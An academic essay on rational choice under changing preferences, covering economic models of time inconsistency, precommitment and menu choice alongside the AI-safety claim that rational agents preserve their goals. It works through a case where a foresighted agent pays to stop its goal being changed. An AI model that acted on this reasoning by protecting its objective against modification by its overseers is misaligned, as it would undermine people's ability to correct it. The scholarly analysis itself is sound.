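# Choosing whether to change one's own goals: rational choice with preferences that differ over time

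## The question, the terms and one worked case

Theories of rational choice usually take an agent's goals as given and address how to pursue them. But an agent can sometimes influence how its goals change. A student choosing between a seminary and a business school has some idea how each would change her ambitions. A smoker can take a drug that dulls the wish to smoke. A computer program able to rewrite its own code could, in principle, rewrite the part that encodes its objective. The usual advice to do whatever best serves one's preferences doesn't settle such cases, because the agent's preferences before and after the choice may favor different options. When a person can influence what she will want later, which preferences should she use to decide?

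Since the 1950s, economists have modelled people whose tastes change, and philosophers have argued over the same problem in work on planning, temptation and personal identity. Writers on artificial intelligence have also discussed it since 2008, and some hold that almost any rational agent would protect its current goals.

### Preferences with dates

An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. A goal is an end that an agent pursues for its own sake. If someone paints a wall blue simply because they like blue walls, the blue wall is a goal, but if they paint it blue to please a landlord, it is a means to some other goal.

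Decision theory describes goals through preferences. An outcome is a way things could turn out, and a preference ranking orders outcomes from worst to best. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a rational ranking is complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, the agent ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. It is also transitive, meaning that if the agent ranks C at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A, it ranks C at least as high as A.

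A utility function assigns numbers to the ranking, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Theorists use lotteries to make the numbers measure how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The ticket's expected utility is the utility of each possible outcome times its probability, added up. If Cardiff gets 1 and Amsterdam gets 0, the ticket's expected utility is 3/4, so Bangkok gets 3/4 too.

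EU = Σ p(outcome) × u(outcome) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4

The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. If we assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok moves to 4, but the traveller's preferences stay the same. We therefore can't compare two people's utilities without some further assumption. Two travellers may rank the cities, and lotteries over them, identically, while one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. The same difficulty arises in comparing one agent's utilities on Monday and Tuesday if its ranking has changed in between.

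A decision tree represents a series of choices as branching points, with a branch for each option and an outcome at the end of every path. A plan specifies in advance which branch to take at each point the agent may reach. In the standard example, from the *Odyssey*, Ulysses first chooses whether to have his crew tie him to the mast before the ship passes the sirens. If they tie him, he has no further choice and reaches home somewhat humiliated. If he sails free, he later chooses whether to stay on the sirens' island for good or sail home with his dignity intact.

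Before setting out, Ulysses prefers sailing home free to sailing home tied, and prefers both to going to the Sirens' island. He also predicts that once he hears the singing, he will rank the island first. No single ranking describes him at both times, so each ranking needs a date. We write A ≻ₜ B when the agent strictly prefers A to B at time t. An agent's time-indexed preferences are its rankings of the same set of outcomes at each date when it chooses. A utility function uₜ represents the ranking at each date numerically.

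### What counts as a change of goal

Suppose an agent wants the wall to match the sofa, believes that the sofa is blue, and reaches for the blue paint. Then the light improves and the agent sees that the sofa is green. It now prefers green paint because it has learned a fact that changes the best means to its goal, but the goal is the same. The structure of Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, separates this kind of change from a change of goal. Beliefs concern states of the world, which the agent cannot control, and desires concern outcomes. Learning changes the probabilities of the states, whereas a change of goal changes the utilities of the outcomes.

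Real cases are harder to classify. A man may lose all interest in sailing when he hears that his brother has drowned, though he always knew that people drown. The news caused the change, but he learned nothing from it about how to get what he used to want, so his goal has changed.

A fixed preference can also look like a changing one if its object depends on the date. Someone who wears a coat in January but not in July has the same preferences all year. Whenever she is asked, she prefers to wear a coat in January and to go without one in July. To find a real change, one has to ask about the same dated outcome at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a would-be saver who changes her mind about how to use the same money on the same day. While her next retirement contribution is some way off, she prefers to save it; when the day comes, she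 prefers to spend it on one more trivial indulgence.

Even the saver may not have changed her goal in the full sense, since she wants a decent retirement throughout. The entry focuses on people like her, who keep some large concern while they waver. It acknowledges that inconsistent choices over time may be inevitable for an agent so transformed that no lasting concern remains. An agent whose only goal is replaced by another is much closer to the second case.

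An agent can also change its future behaviour by accident. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) mentions a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. The collision changes how the rover will act from then on, but the rover never weighed one way of acting against another. Careful calculation does not always prevent such accidents. The paper also describes an agent that forecasts its future on the assumption that its actions cannot alter its later decisions. This agent assigns the same value to two courses of action even when one of them would disrupt its later behaviour, so it may take either. The question of which preferences to consult arises only for an agent that foresees the change, and this agent's forecast leaves the change out.

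### The claim that rational agents keep their goals

The claim at issue is that a rational agent will tend to keep its goals, because it is then more likely to achieve them. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom are its best-known proponents. Southan, Ward and Semler reject the claim in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, where they call it "instrumental goal preservation". Gallow uses the term "desire preservation" in *Instrumental Divergence*.

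"Because" here means that keeping a goal is a means to achieving it, much as saving money or staying healthy is a means to other ends. An agent that still wants something tomorrow will work for it tomorrow, which makes it more likely to happen. An agent might also keep its goals out of inertia, because it values constancy, or because its designers made the goals hard to change, but none of these would support the claim. "Tend" allows for exceptions, such as when the disadvantages of keeping a goal outweigh the value of achieving it.

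So the claim depends on means-rationality, which philosophers usually call instrumental rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines someone as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. The definition does not require the ends to be good. A madman who wants a nuclear war and intends to press the button because he knows it will start one is coherent in this sense, whatever he ought to want.

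The same entry gives a stricter formulation. An agent is incoherent if at time t it intends an end, believes at t that it will achieve the end only if it intends a certain means at t, and yet does not intend that means at t. A new doctoral student can therefore coherently intend to earn her degree without yet intending to file the final paperwork, if she trusts that she will intend to file it when the dissertation is done. A possible change of goal undermines that trust, but the formulation covers only attitudes held at the same time, not how intentions at different times should fit together.

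### The wall case

An agent wants a certain wall to be blue. On Monday it can pay 1 to keep that goal. If it pays nothing, its goal will change overnight and it will want the wall to be green instead. On Tuesday it paints the wall.

The tree therefore starts with a choice point on Monday. One branch leads to a Tuesday on which the agent still wants blue, and the other to a Tuesday on which it wants green. Each branch ends in a second choice point, where the agent paints the wall blue or green. Under the utility function of an agent that wants blue, a blue wall is worth 10 and a green wall 0. These values are reversed for an agent that wants green. The fee subtracts 1 under either function.

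| Monday | Goal on Tuesday | Wall | Worth by the blue function | Worth by the green function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 | Blue | Blue | 9 | −1 |
| Pay 1 | Blue | Green | −1 | 9 |
| Pay nothing | Green | Blue | 10 | 0 |
| Pay nothing | Green | Green | 0 | 10 |

Both paints are available and cost the same, the agent knows the whole decision tree on Monday, and nothing that matters happens after Tuesday. No outcome is uncertain, so expected utility is just utility. Apart from the fee, the agent cares only about the colour of the wall. It places no value on being pleased with the wall, and neither utility function assigns any value to having one goal rather than another.

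The formal model of Everitt and colleagues has a similar structure. Each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the agent's utility function for the next step. Utility depends only on the moves in the world and on what the agent then observes, so a change of goal does not in itself affect utility. If the agent avoids the change, it does so because of the consequences.

The example uses paint colours because hardly anyone will think a wish for blue wiser or more decent than a wish for green, so it sets aside the question of what the agent ought to want. It also differs from the case of Ulysses, whose ropes stop him from acting on his wish for the island but not from having it. The fee on Monday affects the wish itself and leaves the agent free to choose either paint.

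### Two ways of ranking the future

The table gives the value of each path under each function, but the agent also needs a rule for which function to use when it chooses on Monday. An agent using current-goal evaluation ranks all future outcomes by the goal it has when it chooses, while one using goal-of-the-time evaluation ranks each outcome by the goal it will have when that outcome occurs. The path on which the agent pays nothing, comes to want green and paints the wall green is worth 0 on Monday under current-goal evaluation, because the wall is not blue. It is worth 10 under goal-of-the-time evaluation, because the agent will want a green wall by the time it has one. Much of the dispute over goal preservation comes from authors applying different rules.

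Everitt and colleagues write both rules as sums over future steps. Let hₖ be everything that has happened up to and including step k, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later steps count for less. An agent choosing at time t then maximises the expected value of one of these sums, taken over all steps k from t onwards:

- current-goal evaluation: Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ)
- goal-of-the-time evaluation: Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ)

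The two sums differ only in the subscript on u. In the upper sum it stays at t, however far ahead the agent looks. In the lower sum it advances with the outcome, and the agent selects the function uₖ₊₁ by its action at step k. Everitt and colleagues call agents that use the lower sum hedonistic, because they want their future selves to rate their situation highly at every step.

They also keep evaluation separate from prediction. An agent can judge the future by its current utility function and still predict that future wrongly, by assuming that it will keep choosing as it does now. In the wall case, such an agent would give up its goal on Monday and still expect to paint the wall blue.

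Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved the rewrite beneficial. It follows the current-goal rule, because before rewriting its utility function it must prove the rewrite "useful according to the present utility function" (Schmidhuber, quoted in Hibbard 2011, *Model-based Utility Functions*).

Current-goal evaluation is appealing because the agent on Monday has only Monday's wants. A parent offered a pill that would make her indifferent to her children would hardly count her later contentment as a reason to take it. The other rule, which uses the agent's later goals, seems natural in other cases. Someone who lays down wine for ten years, and knows she will come to prefer sweeter wine, buys sweet wine. A defender of current-goal evaluation can reply that the buyer already wants to enjoy a good bottle in ten years,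 so the sweet wine serves a current goal. That reply doesn't work for the green wall, because the agent on Monday wants a colour and has no interest in enjoying the result.

Goal-of-the-time evaluation also needs the blue and green functions to share a common scale. Current-goal evaluation doesn't, because an agent using it on Monday scores both branches with the blue function. Under goal-of-the-time evaluation, the agent compares a value from the blue function on one branch with a value from the green function on the other, so a 10 must mean the same thing in both. Halving every value in the green function would leave the agent's Tuesday preferences unchanged, but it would lower the value of changing the goal and getting a green wall from 10 to 5. Nothing in the agent's choices could show which number is right. The case stipulates that a favoured wall is worth 10 under either function.

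## 1955 to 1976: economists model a chooser whose tastes will change

In the wall case, the agent knows on Monday what it will want on Tuesday. The economists who first modelled this kind of foresight were thinking of ordinary impatience, which grows as a pleasure comes near. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who chooses the best plan for spreading her consumption over a period. He asked whether she would keep to it if she could reconsider and everything turned out as she had expected, and concluded that she generally would not.

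### Why plans come undone

Strotz's consumer has a fixed stock to use up by a known date, like a sailor rationing fresh water on a voyage. Whatever she consumes at a given moment has some utility for her, and she weights that utility by how far away the moment is. Strotz worked in continuous time, but the argument is easier to follow in days. On day s, she picks the plan that maximises

Φₛ = Σ λ(t − s) × u(cₜ)

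Here cₜ is her consumption on day t, and u(cₜ) is its utility. The discount function λ gives the weight on utility at each delay, and λ(0) = 1, so the present day counts in full. Over time u stays the same, but each future day gets closer, so its weight changes.

A date can also matter for its own sake. Strotz's example is the pleasure of drinking champagne next September 26. If he values it highly because that day is his birthday, his preference is fixed, like the wish to wear a coat in January. But the weight he gives the champagne changes each day if he values it more only because it is getting closer.

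Suppose someone can choose between a reward worth 10 on day 10 and one worth 15 on day 11. She discounts each reward by dividing its value by one plus the number of days she must wait. A second person instead multiplies the value by 0.8 for each day of waiting.

| Day of ranking | 10 on day 10, divided by (1 + delay) | 15 on day 11, divided by (1 + delay) | 10 on day 10, at 0.8 a day | 15 on day 11, at 0.8 a day |
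|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.91 | 1.25 | 1.07 | 1.29 |
| Day 9 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9.6 |
| Day 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 12 |

On day 0, both people prefer to wait for the larger reward. The first is indifferent by day 9, and on day 10 she takes the smaller reward of 10. She has learned nothing new and is ranking the same two dated rewards, so her preference has changed. For the second person, the later reward is worth 1.2 times the earlier one on every day, so she waits.

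Her advantage comes from having a constant discount factor and has little to do with patience. Someone with a constant factor of 0.6 is far more impatient and would take the 10, because on day 10 the later reward is worth only 9 to him. But he would have made the same choice on day 0. A varying factor makes reversals possible but doesn't cause one in every choice. If the later reward were 30, the first person would prefer it throughout.

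Strotz proved that only a constant factor keeps plans stable in general. On day s, the consumer weights day t + 1 relative to day t by the ratio λ(t + 1 − s)/λ(t − s). She divides her stock so that the last unit consumed adds the same weighted utility on every day, since otherwise she could gain by moving a unit from one day to another. When she plans again on day s + 1, both days are one day closer and the ratio is λ(t − s)/λ(t − s − 1). If it differs from the old ratio, she can now gain by moving a unit, and she abandons the plan. For the plan to survive every review, the ratio λ(d + 1)/λ(d) must therefore be the same number k at every delay d. Since λ(0) = 1, this gives λ(1) = k, λ(2) = k², and in general

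λ(d) = kᵈ

A discount function of this form is also sufficient. Each passing day multiplies the weight of every future day by 1/k. Multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change the ranking of plans. Strotz called this the "harmony case".

Economists now call choices dynamically consistent if a plan judged best at one date is still judged best when the time comes to carry it out. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* adds the condition that the agent receives no new information and makes no involuntary error, so someone who cancels a picnic because it rains is not dynamically inconsistent.

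Strotz suspected that most people are born with discount functions that weight the near future too heavily for their plans to be stable. His evidence was anecdotal. The US Army attracted recruits by offering leave from the day they enlisted, and car dealers advertised that buyers would owe nothing for two months. He also attributed the spending habits of poor Americans to a failure to plan, although the social scientists he cited traced those habits to anxiety over low and irregular incomes. Experimental psychologists have since provided better support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their research suggests that people and other animals often prefer a larger, later reward when both rewards are distant, but switch to the smaller, earlier one when it is close.

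### Three responses to a foreseeable change

A consumer who discounts in this way can respond to her coming change of taste in several ways. Suppose that on Friday she has $66 to spend over three days. She again divides by one plus the delay, so Friday, Saturday and Sunday have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. If each day's utility is the natural logarithm of the dollars she spends that day, the best plan splits the money in proportion to the weights: $36, $18 and $12.

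On Saturday, she has $30 left. Saturday now has a weight of 1 and Sunday a weight of 1/2, so she wants to spend $20 and leave $10 for Sunday. If she did not foresee this, she has made a naive choice, which means choosing the plan that looks best now without allowing for changes in one's preferences. Strotz called such people spendthrifts. They repeatedly spend more than they planned, but they needn't be especially greedy.

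If she does see it coming, she can precommit by acting now to remove or penalise options that her later self would otherwise take. On Friday, she might ask a friend to keep $12 until Sunday. She would pay up to about 29 cents for this, because at that price the enforced plan is worth as much to her on Friday as spending $36, $20 and $10. Strotz saw the same motive in people who put money into savings plans with poor returns. He took his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He thought that precommitment would be more common if people were surer of their future tastes and opportunities. Because they are unsure, they will also pay to keep their options open.

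If she can't bind herself, she can use what Strotz called consistent planning and Hammond later called sophisticated choice. She predicts what her later self will do and chooses the best plan that her later self will carry out. On Friday, she works out that on Saturday she will spend two thirds of whatever money is left. She then drops the plan of $36, $18 and $12, because she won't follow it, and looks for the best amount to spend on Friday given how she will spend the rest.

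Strotz thought that, under certainty, a person who foresees the conflict would always rather precommit than plan around it. He also described a remedy that changes the preferences themselves. Parents teach children to be thrifty, and some children learn only to act as if they discounted at a constant rate, with an occasional binge when their original impatience breaks through. In others, he suggested, the training changes their tastes and the conflict disappears. These people are better at carrying out their plans because they have lost a preference they used to have, so changing one's preferences can make them stable.

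### Planning against one's later selves

Strotz's account of how a sophisticated consumer should calculate was incomplete. He advised her to replace her real discount function with a constant-rate one that matches it at the present moment, and then to follow the plan that results. In the weekend example, his rule takes the factor of 1/2 between Friday and Saturday and uses it between Saturday and Sunday too. The weights become 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and the plan becomes $37.71, $18.86 and $9.43. She will follow this plan on Saturday, but on Friday she would rank it below $36, $20 and $10, which she would also follow.

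Robert Pollak corrected the rule in *Consistent Planning* (1968). In Strotz's derivation, the consumer at each moment can rearrange her spending within a short interval but must leave a fixed amount for the time after it. A real consumer can leave more by spending less, and her later self will decide what to do with the extra money. The right method is to work backwards from the end, finding what each later self would do with any amount it might inherit. Strotz had acknowledged in a footnote that he had not yet finished his work on the case in which a person chooses consumption one period at a time.

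In the weekend example, if Friday's spending is c, Saturday's will be two thirds of (66 − c) and Sunday's one third. The consumer on Friday therefore maximises

ln c + 1/2 × ln[2/3 × (66 − c)] + 1/3 × ln[1/3 × (66 − c)]

The fractions inside the brackets only add constants, so she maximises ln c + 5/6 × ln(66 − c) and spends $36. The naive consumer also spends $36 on Friday, for a different reason, and from then on the two behave identically. Pollak showed that they always spend the same amounts when utility is logarithmic. Foresight gives the sophisticated consumer a reason to save less, since she will misspend some of what she saves, and a reason to save more, since she will otherwise have little left for Sunday. With logarithmic utility these reasons cancel exactly. With other utility functions they may not, and foresight may lead her to save more or less.

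Working backwards can also fail to produce an answer. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari's *On the Existence of a Consistent Course of Action when Tastes are Changing* (1973) treats a person's successive selves as players in a game. Each self controls only its own consumption but cares about what the others consume. A sophisticated plan must be the best the earliest self can get, given how the later selves will react, and Peleg and Yaari showed that such a plan may not exist.

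The difficulty comes from sudden jumps in a later self's behaviour. Suppose that on Saturday someone would spend moderately if she had less than $30, but would spend everything if she had $30 or more. On Friday, she wants to leave as much as possible without causing herself to spend it all. Leaving $29.90 is better than leaving $29, and $29.99 is better still. If money is perfectly divisible, she can always leave slightly more and stay below $30, so no amount is best.

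At exactly $30, the later self may be indifferent between moderation and splurging, and the problem goes away if she settles the tie in favor of moderation. But with several earlier selves, two of them may want a tie settled in different ways. Peleg and Yaari therefore looked for an equilibrium, in which no self can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. This is a weaker standard, since a game can have several equilibria, and some can leave every self worse off than another plan they could have followed together.

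This trouble doesn't arise in the wall case. There are only two choice points and two colours, and on Tuesday the agent has a strict preference on every branch, so working backwards always gives an answer.

### Hammond's potential addict

Strotz's consumer grows impatient simply because time passes. People's actions can also change their tastes. In *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976), the economist Peter Hammond dealt with both kinds of change by using preferences on a decision tree instead of a discount function.

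His best-known example, which Lotito sets out in full, is a person deciding whether to try an addictive drug. At the first choice point, n₀, she can take it or refuse. If she takes it, she reaches a second choice point, n₁, where she can stop or carry on. There are three outcomes:

- a: she takes the drug while it is harmless, then stops
- b: she becomes an addict
- c: she never takes the drug

At n₀, she would most like to enjoy the drug without consequences (a), but she would rather abstain (c) than become an addict (b). By n₁ she is addicted and ranks b above a, and c is no longer available.

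At n₀, the naive chooser compares the three outcomes, picks a, and takes the drug. At n₁, she consults her preferences again and keeps taking it. She ends up with b, the outcome she ranked last at n₀, even though each choice followed her preferences at the time.

The sophisticated chooser first considers what she would do at n₁. She sees that she would carry on, so taking the drug would lead to b and she can't get a. At n₀ she prefers c to b, so she refuses the drug. Lotito counts her as dynamically consistent because she carries out the plan she adopts, but her preferences still reverse, and she gives up a because of it. A resolute chooser would take the drug and then stop as planned, against her preference at n₁. Philosophers came to defend this approach in the 1980s.

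Hammond found that sophisticated and naive choice share a fault he called incoherence, meaning that the choices do not correspond to any preference relation. The fault appears when some outcomes are removed from the tree. Outcome b drops out if a doctor will supply only a few doses, and a drops out if a single dose is enough to cause lasting addiction. If someone has already given her the drug, c drops out and she faces only the choice at n₁.

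| Outcomes available | Naive chooser gets | Sophisticated chooser gets |
|---|---|---|
| a and c | a | a |
| b and c | c | c |
| a and b | b | b |
| a, b and c | b | c |

When only two outcomes are available, both choosers take a over c, c over b, and b over a. These choices form a cycle, so no single ranking could produce them. The last row shows another choice that no single ranking could explain. The sophisticated chooser takes a when the alternative is c, but switches to c once b is added, although she doesn't want b and doesn't end up with it. This makes sense to her on the first day, because adding b makes a unattainable. But an observer who saw only the available outcomes and her choices could not describe her as pursuing one fixed goal.

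Hammond's general result is that, under special assumptions, naive and sophisticated choice are coherent if and only if they coincide. They coincide when the agent's tastes are "essentially consistent", and otherwise both are incoherent. He summarises the result in *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, the University of Warwick's list of his papers with abstracts.

Tastes can change without causing this problem. Suppose the person at n₀ dislikes the drug even when it is harmless, and ranks c above a and a above b, but would still come to prefer b to a if she became addicted at n₁. Both choosers now refuse the drug whenever they can, because c ranks first. Both keep taking it if someone has already got them addicted. A single ranking, c above b above a, describes all these choices.

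Naive and sophisticated consumers can even spend exactly as someone whose tastes never change would. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, called such preferences effectively consistent and gave two sufficient conditions for them when there is a single commodity. In the weekend example, both consumers spend $36, $20 and $10, as would a person who permanently gave Friday, Saturday and Sunday weights of 1, 5/9 and 5/18. Spending alone therefore can't reveal whether a person's preferences have changed. An offer to lock up Sunday's money might, because on Friday the sophisticated consumer would pay up to 29 cents for it, while the person with fixed weights would pay nothing, and neither would the naive consumer, who expects to keep to her plan.

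### Naive and sophisticated choice in the wall case

The wall case has the same structure as the potential addict's problem. Getting a blue wall for free corresponds to a, getting a green wall to b, and paying 1 for a blue wall to c. On Monday the agent ranks them a, c, b, with values of 10, 9 and 0 by the blue function. If it pays nothing, it will rank b above a on Tuesday.

A naive agent expects to paint the wall blue whether or not it pays the fee of 1, so it doesn't pay and expects an outcome worth 10. On Tuesday it paints the wall green, which is worth 0 by the function it used on Monday.

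A sophisticated agent first considers Tuesday and sees that it will paint the wall blue only if it has paid. Paying is therefore worth 9 and not paying is worth 0, so it pays, and it would pay any fee below 10. If its goal would change only with probability p, not paying would have an expected value of 10 × (1 − p), so the agent would pay the fee of 1 whenever p was above one in ten.

So an agent that foresees a change of goal, and judges the results by its current goal, will give up something to prevent the change. This is the part of the goal-preservation claim that the early economic models support.

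Foresight has this effect only when combined with current-goal evaluation. Strotz's consumer and Hammond's addict both use that rule, since each ranks the whole future by the preferences they have when they choose. An agent that predicts Tuesday equally well but uses goal-of-the-time evaluation assigns a value of 9 to paying and 10 to not paying, so it keeps its money and lets the goal change.

Even when the agent evaluates outcomes by its current goal, it keeps that goal only as a means to getting a blue wall. Suppose the agent could also pay 0.5 on Monday to have all the green paint removed. Its goal would still change overnight, but on Tuesday it could only paint the wall blue, an outcome worth 9.5 by the blue function. The agent would choose this over paying 1 to keep its goal. On Tuesday it would have a wall it did not want, worth −0.5 by the green function, but the agent does not count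 that on Monday. A sophisticated agent therefore gives up its goal when precommitment costs less than keeping it.

Monday's ranking settles the wall case because the economists stipulate that an agent chooses by its present preferences. Strotz applied this rule at every date. He held that a man may rationally drop yesterday's plan because "to-day he is a different person with a new discount function", and that the same man may rationally try to make sure that he does tomorrow what is best by today's desires. The agent may therefore protect blue on Monday, but if it wants green on Tuesday, it may equally ignore its Monday preference.

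Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers who take turns controlling an estate, each with his own favorites among the others. The brother in charge may tie up the money in a trust or spend heavily on his favorites while he can, and nothing in the theory of choice shows that his wishes should outrank the next brother's. Strotz therefore thought it meaningless to speak of respecting the consumer's choice when her choices at different dates conflict. He considered the ethical questions "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

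Strotz did suggest letting people bind themselves, provided the arrangement began a couple of years later. A person deciding today how to divide her spending between 1960 and 1970 is probably as good a judge as anyone, because neither date is close enough to tempt her. The delay helps with impatience because it makes the chooser fairly impartial between the dates, but it doesn't help with the wall, because an agent that wants blue on Monday is no more impartial between the colours than one that wants green on Tuesday.

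## 1977 to 2005: goal change as a choice over future option sets

Strotz and Hammond modelled a person whose ranking of options changes when her tastes do. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, instead proposed that tastes are stable over time and similar between people, so an economist who sees behaviour change should look for a change in prices or incomes. If they are right, people never choose between goals. They only build up or run down the skills and habits that affect how easily they can satisfy their lasting goals.

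### One ranking for life

In this theory, people want things they produce from purchased goods, time and skill. A concertgoer, for example, wants to appreciate music, and she produces that appreciation from hours of listening and a trained ear. Her utility function is U(M, Z), where M is her appreciation of music and Z is everything else. The function stays fixed while her skill grows. Each year of listening adds to what Stigler and Becker call her music capital, and the more she has, the more appreciation she gets from each hour of listening.

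Suppose a concertgoer's time is worth $30 an hour, and at first an hour yields one unit of music appreciation. After ten years of concerts it yields three, so the price of a unit has fallen from $30 to $10. She consumes more appreciation, just as she would buy more apples if they became cheaper. On this theory only the price has changed, though her friends may think she has acquired a taste for Mozart.

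Heroin has the opposite effect. Each dose runs down the stock the user needs to produce euphoria, so he later needs more heroin for the same euphoria. If a unit of euphoria comes to require two doses instead of one, and he cuts back only from ten units to eight, he takes sixteen doses instead of ten and gets less euphoria. Stigler and Becker concluded that demand insensitive to price causes addiction, whereas others had thought that addiction causes the insensitivity. They added that a user who foresaw the consequences accurately is better off than he would be if someone had stopped him. Their theory excludes Hammond's potential addict, because a person who ranks the options the same way at both choice points has no later preference to guard against.

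Stigler and Becker treated impatience in the same way. They knew of no significant behaviour that a preference for earlier consumption had helped to explain, and they held that stable tastes, consistently applied, imply a discount rate of zero. A zero rate gives every day the same weight, which rules out Strotz's reversals. Psychologists have since found such reversals in experiments, which is evidence against Stigler and Becker on this point.

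Restating the wall case in these terms changes the answer. The agent has one ranking throughout if it always wants a wall that pleases it and the overnight change affects only which colour does so. It will then be pleased with its wall whether or not it pays, so it keeps its money, as it would under goal-of-the-time evaluation. But the original agent wanted a colour and placed no value on being pleased, so the restatement removes the change of goal only by giving the agent a different goal. The theory fits music better, since the young concertgoer plausibly wanted to enjoy herself all along.

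### The objection that every choice fits

A critic can object that this method never fails. Hammond's choosers picked a over c, c over b, and b over a, and no single ranking of a, b and c fits those choices. But we can describe the outcomes more finely, so that "addicted, having turned down a chance to stop" and "addicted, having turned down a chance never to start" count as different outcomes. If we split a and c in the same way, the three choices involve six outcomes, and a single ranking fits them easily.

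The same trick works for any choices. If the description of an outcome can include the date and the other options available, no two choices need to share an outcome. No pattern of choices is then inconsistent, so none could disprove the claim that preferences are stable.

Stigler and Becker called their own hypothesis "trivial", because it merely tells economists to apply standard reasoning as widely as possible. They similarly objected that the rival view, which lets tastes change, gives economists "endless degrees of freedom". They made their own theory testable by allowing behaviour to change only because skills, prices or incomes do, and by requiring demand to obey the usual laws, such as falling when the price rises. The theory predicts, for instance, that a tax will reduce addicts' use of a harmfully addictive good less than their use of a beneficially addictive one.

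Such restrictions help only if someone can check the stocks independently. If the only sign of a person's music capital is how much she listens, an economist can still adjust the assumed stock to fit whatever she does.

A theory can also let the description of an outcome include the options the agent turned down, but limit how those options may matter. Testing such a theory requires evidence about how people value option sets themselves.

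### Choosing among menus

In economics, a menu is a set of options from which an agent will later pick one. Someone who chooses between a current account and a bond that she can't sell until she retires is choosing between menus, because only the current account lets her spend the money before then. Her choice today is evidence of what she thinks she would do later and whether she would welcome it.

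Strotz started with what the person wants at each date and assumed that she predicts her later choices correctly. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, objected that assumptions about expectations are hard to test directly, while choices among menus are observable, at least in principle. Suppose someone strictly prefers a menu A to a menu that combines A with B, and is indifferent between the combined menu and B alone. She evidently expects to choose from B if she can, and would prefer not to make that choice.

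If an agent's tastes are known and fixed, she values a menu by its best item. If she likes fish better than steak, a restaurant that serves both is as good to her as one that serves only fish. People can depart from this standard by wanting more options or by wanting fewer.

### Leaving room for unknown tastes

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who want more. Such a person ranks every menu at least as high as any smaller menu contained in it, and she may strictly prefer fish and steak together to either alone. Kreps also required that if adding some options to a menu gains her nothing, adding them to a larger version of that menu gains her nothing either. He showed that a person who meets these conditions chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. One can write the value of a menu A as

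V(A) = Σₛ pₛ × max uₛ(x), taking the maximum over the items x in A

Each s is a taste she may turn out to have, pₛ is its probability, and uₛ is its utility function. For each taste, she finds the utility of the item she would like best, then averages these utilities, weighted by pₛ.

Suppose the agent in the wall case thinks it is equally likely to want blue or green on Tuesday, and values each wall by the goal it will have then. A menu with only blue paint is worth 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 0 = 5, and so is a menu with only green. With both paints, the agent gets 10 whichever goal it turns out to have. On Monday it would therefore give up as much as 5 in value to keep the green paint, even if it wants blue that day.

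Kreps's formula doesn't specify why the tastes are uncertain. A diner who books a table for next week may have the same goal throughout, to eat what she feels like eating, without knowing what that will be. Choices among menus also don't determine the probabilities of the tastes, because halving a taste's probability and doubling its utilities leaves the value of every menu unchanged. David Ahn and Todd Sarver showed that one can recover both the probabilities and the sizes of the utilities by combining menu choices with the person's later choices, provided she anticipates those later choices correctly. This helps somewhat with the common scale that goal-of-the-time evaluation needs, but only for an agent that already weighs its possible future tastes against one another.

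### Temptation and the Strotz form

People may also want fewer options. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger and knows that by noon she will crave the hamburger. She may book a table at a vegetarian restaurant either because she expects to give in to the craving or because she expects to resist it and resisting is unpleasant.

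Their theory has four axioms. The person's ranking of menus is complete and transitive, it is continuous, and it satisfies a version of the usual independence condition for lotteries. The new axiom is Set Betweenness: if A is at least as good as B, then the menu combining them is no better than A and no worse than B. An option she turns down can therefore hurt her by tempting her but can never help, and only the most tempting option counts. The four axioms hold exactly when the value of a menu takes the form

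U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Here u ranks items when nothing else is available, and v measures how tempting they are. Both maximums run over the items in A. Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 3. At a restaurant that serves both, the sums are 10 and 7, so she eats the vegetarian dish, and the menu is worth 10 − 3 = 7. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10, so she would give up as much as 3 to avoid a hamburger she isn't going to eat. If the hamburger's v rises to 8, the sums are 10 and 12. She eats the hamburger, and the menu is worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as a menu with only the hamburger.

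This is a case of redescription under restrictions, because eating the vegetarian dish when a hamburger is on offer is a different outcome from eating it when one isn't. Set Betweenness gives the theory content by ruling out some behaviour. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations might accumulate, which could make a combined menu worse than either of its parts, but Set Betweenness excludes this. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009) that the axiom excludes plausible kinds of temptation.

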